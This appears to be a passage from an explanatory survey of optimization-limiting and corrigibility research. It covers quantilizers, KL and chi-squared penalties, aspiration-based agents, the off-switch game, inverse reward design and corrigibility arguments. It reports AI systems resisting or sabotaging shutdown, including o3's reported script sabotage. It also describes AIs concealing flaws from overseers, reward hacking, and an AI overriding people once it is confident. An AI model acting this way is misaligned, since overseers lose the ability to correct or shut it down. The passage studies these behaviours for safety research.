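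Corrupted rewards are a more favourable case, in which an agent sees the wrong reward in a few states. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that a quantilizing agent's regret is close to zero if the fraction of such states is small and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Suppose that true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one state in 10,000 shows a false reward. The agent picks at random among the states that seem to be worth at least 0.99. At most about 1 percent of these show false rewards, so its average true reward is at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A maximizer could settle in a state with a false reward and get no true reward.

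Repeated choices are a serious weakness of quantilizers, as MIRI acknowledges. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses 20 steps one after another, it can make a particular sequence about a million (2^20) times more likely than under the trusted distribution. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but the plans then have to cover everything that matters. Harm also accumulates with heavy use. At the junction, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that made a million decisions a day would cause about 100 crashes a day, compared with one under the trusted distribution.

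A quantilizer's safety also depends on the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that an agent satisfied with any good enough result might build a maximizer to do its work, and argues that a quantilizer won't if that plan would be very unusual under the distribution. This argument is plausible for a distribution based on how doctors behave, but less so for one based on programmers, who often write software that maximizes things.

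### Staying close to existing behaviour

Developers already limit optimization by penalizing a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind can make even a very poor proxy useful. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that starts by choosing at random among the policies (ways of behaving) that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or about what people want. Its average value is V₀, the value of the useless but harmless robot lying on the floor. It then adjusts its probabilities to maximize

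k × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting probabilities)

where k is the optimization pressure. The theorem is that for any limit on the information in the proxy, even a tiny fraction of a bit, there is some proxy within the limit and some positive k for which the average value is higher than V₀. The main condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to choose between.

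This happens because under light pressure the true value changes by about k times the covariance between the proxy and the true value. If the two are positively related, even weakly, a small push toward a higher proxy value helps. At the junction the covariance is about 0.04, so a power of 1 raises the expected value by about 0.04. With far more power, the agent usually crashed the trains. Goldilocks' Law doesn't specify where the turning point is or how large the gain will be. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but developers would still have to find it. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting an agent's capability limits how much good it can do, and they consider avoiding this tradeoff an important open problem.

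Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that developers could in principle check. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that arise under some *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The correlation can break down completely elsewhere. Reward hacking, by their definition, means that optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. They prove that

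true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each action has a ratio, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1.

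Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy has improved by 0.9. The true reward must then have improved by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.4. If the correlation were only 0.3, the bound would be negative, so it would not guarantee any improvement.

The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so a rare but enormous change barely affects it. In the heavy-tailed example, where a model wrote a vastly overrated reply one time in 100,000, the KL divergence is about 0.0003, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. A quantilizer is even stricter, because it caps every ratio instead of the average.

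Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring how far the agent departs from the base policy in the situations it reaches, and not just in the actions it chooses in each situation, which is the usual measure. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it when only actions were compared, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

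They compared the penalties in several simulations. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Usual KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
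| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The agent always did much worse than the base policy without a penalty, and always did better than it with the chi-squared penalty. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the agent with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. It achieved only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. A language model trained against a learned reward started with a score of 16.37 and ended at 9.16 with no penalty, 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, so the choice between the two penalties mattered much less there.

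However, these figures come from the penalty strength that worked best for each method, and finding it required knowing the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength based on r, but estimating r also requires some knowledge of the true reward.

A more basic objection, which also applies to quantilizers, is that a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour discourages new discoveries as well as new kinds of disaster. People mostly want very capable AI for those discoveries. Taylor and colleagues cite Christiano's warning that if safety methods don't keep up with capability, a gap will open between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently. Competing developers would then be tempted to weaken the penalty.

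### Aiming for a set level

Another approach is to give the agent a goal that doesn't require maximizing anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose user gives it an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable results, none of which counts as better than another. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each.

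The agent first uses its model of the world to work out which average results it can still achieve from each situation. It then chooses an action fairly freely. If that action would overshoot the target on average, the agent chooses at random between it and another that would undershoot. Suppose the target is to sell 10 cups of lemonade, and the chosen action would lead to 12 sales on average and the other to 4. The agent takes the first with a probability of three quarters and the second with a probability of one quarter, which gives an average of 10. After each step, it sets a new target for the remaining steps.

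Dima and colleagues prove that if the aspiration is achievable, the agent's expected result will be within it. Many courses of action usually satisfy the aspiration, so the agent can choose among them based on safety. It might stay close to what people normally do, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause disorder in its surroundings. The researchers recommend against maximizing these measures of safety too, because the measures could be flawed like any other proxy. They prefer to leave some of the choice to chance, since a random action is "very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

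The proof covers finite worlds in which the agent never returns to an earlier state and knows the probability of every consequence. Early experiments suggest that agents could learn the necessary quantities by trial and error when there is only one thing to measure. The guarantee also applies only to averages. An agent that buys 20 pieces of fruit half the time and none the rest buys ten on average. The designers could tell it to reduce this variation, but an agent that reduced it as much as possible would again have a reason to take control of its suppliers.

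A modest target also doesn't protect attributes the goal omits. Suppose the recommendation system's designers ask for revenue and engagement that add up to 10, instead of as much of both as possible. The system can meet this target with all four attributes at 5, for a true value of 20, or with diversity and well-being at zero, for a true value of 10. The maximizer always reduced both omitted attributes to zero, while this system's goal just doesn't require keeping them up. If the system chose at random, it would usually leave them somewhere in between.

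Finally, a set level can be too high to be safe, even if it is finite. If an agent has to make a trillion paperclips and people would rather it didn't, any plan that works may involve stopping them from interfering.

### Uncertainty about the goal

The designs so far make a fixed goal less dangerous, but in 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed that a machine shouldn't treat its goal as fixed. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach the robot.

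*The Off-Switch Game*, which they published the following year, shows how this could make a robot accept being switched off. The robot has a plan and can carry it out, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Suppose it assigns a 60 percent chance to the plan being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance to it being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan, the person will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot leaves the off switch alone because a person's decision to use it is evidence that the plan is bad.

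The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if people make mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the plan is bad. If it is 99 percent confident that the plan is good, it will therefore act without giving the choice to a person who errs more than 1 percent of the time. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it is wrong about the plan.

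Yudkowsky calls one version of this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an AI has learned everything it can from people, it gains nothing by asking them again, and it will act on its best estimate of what they want even if they object. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the original problem remains, because the AI is still optimizing for a flawed goal. Taylor and colleagues warned against this sort of dependence, where the AI defers to people only while it has something left to learn from them.

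The AI can also become confident too early because its model of people is wrong. Suppose the recommendation system considers many possible goals, but none that includes well-being. Its designers see that users are miserable and try to switch it off. The system's recommendations are excellent by every goal it considers possible, so it can only conclude that the designers are mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber and colleagues, later showed that a robot might have reason to avoid being switched off even when its model of people is correct and they are perfectly rational. If it knows something they don't, it may expect them to stop a plan they would approve if they had full information.

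In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the AI is uncertain about its true goal and treats the written one as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. The call centre manager asked for short calls when operators' calls were either chatty or brisk. "Prefer brisk calls" and "prefer the shortest possible calls" would then have led to the same behaviour, so the manager's wording is no evidence about whether operators should hang up on callers. An operator who reasoned this way wouldn't know whether hanging up was good or bad and, if cautious, wouldn't try it.

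This addresses extremal errors directly, because it makes an agent most careful where the proxy is least reliable. But a cautious agent avoids everything its designers didn't consider, including good ideas. It could ask the designers instead, but almost everything in a complicated world is new in some respect, so it would need a sensible idea of which differences matter. The agent also needs an accurate model of how people choose proxies, and that model could be slightly wrong.

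### Whether errors shrink or grow

Corrigibility is meant to preserve people's ability to correct an AI even when the AI's own estimates are wrong. Christiano argued in a 2017 essay that an AI only has to be roughly corrigible at the start. Such an AI would want to help its overseers, who want it to be safe, so it would tell them about its flaws and help to fix them. He described corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts close enough to it would become more corrigible over time, much as a ball placed anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls towards the bottom.

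As a toy example, suppose an AI's error is 10 on some scale, each round of correction halves it, and each round of new training then adds 1. The error falls to 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, and levels off at 2. It never reaches zero, but this is good enough if people can live with an error of 2. If each round instead increased the error by 20 percent, because the AI had become better at hiding its flaws, the error would pass 60 within ten rounds. People disagree about which case is more realistic, and for which kinds of error.

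Errors about what people want seem likely to shrink. If an AI values green tea slightly too much but lets people adjust it, they will correct the error as soon as anybody complains. An error in the AI's willingness to accept correction can persist. For example, if an AI accepts every correction except those that would reveal its past mistakes, the exception is small, but people can't remove a flaw they never learn about. A system may therefore tolerate large errors about what people want, yet become seriously misaligned because of a small error in its willingness to accept correction.

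Yudkowsky's main reply is that deference conflicts with most goals. Almost any goal, even fetching coffee, is easier to achieve if nobody switches the machine off first. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, point out that a system has a natural incentive to conceal a defect in its objective if it knows people would repair it, because it would then probably not fulfil its present objective. Yudkowsky also expects some of the reasoning that undermines deference to appear only in very intelligent systems, so good behaviour in weaker ones would offer little reassurance.

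MIRI's early attempts to design an AI that wouldn't resist being shut down had problems. If an AI expects 10 points from continuing its work and 3 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the off switch. The designers could make it indifferent by giving it 7 extra points for shutting down, but if they gave it 8, it would try to get itself switched off. Even an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new system it creates.

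Christiano proposes an AI that tries to do what its overseer would want it to do now, and the overseer wants a working off switch. This avoids part of this problem, because the AI isn't supposed to derive the value of being corrected from some other goal. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against AIs that care mainly about distant outcomes, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces such AIs, which is a factual question.

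Cross and colleagues suggest that quantilizers might also be easier to control or redirect than maximizers, which could try to get around any attempt to correct them. If a person in the AI's position would disable an off switch one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. This protection doesn't require the AI to value correction, but it has the same limits as the rest of the quantilizer's guarantee.

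Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a more direct approach by giving an agent several separate goals in a strict order of priority. Deference to people and keeping the off switch available come before honesty, low impact and the task itself, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. Nayebi proves that such an agent obeys in a version of the off-switch game, and that the chance of a violation stays limited over many steps if the agent has learned each goal with only a small error. These proofs support Christiano's view, but they assume that training has put the goals in the right order and that the errors are small in the relevant situations. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever stop being corrigible.

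The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down partway through a set of math problems. The model o3 did this much more often when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers suspected that training on math and code had rewarded getting around obstacles more than following instructions. If so, a fairly ordinary flaw in the reward made the models harder to correct, even though nobody gave them a goal of survival.

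Training can also make models more corrigible. Li and colleagues taught their models explanations that made harmful attempts to avoid replacement much rarer, although the results of Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a later reward could undo this effect. Christiano's argument predicts that a model's corrigibility will improve over many rounds because the model helps to find and repair its own flaws, but no experiment has yet shown this.
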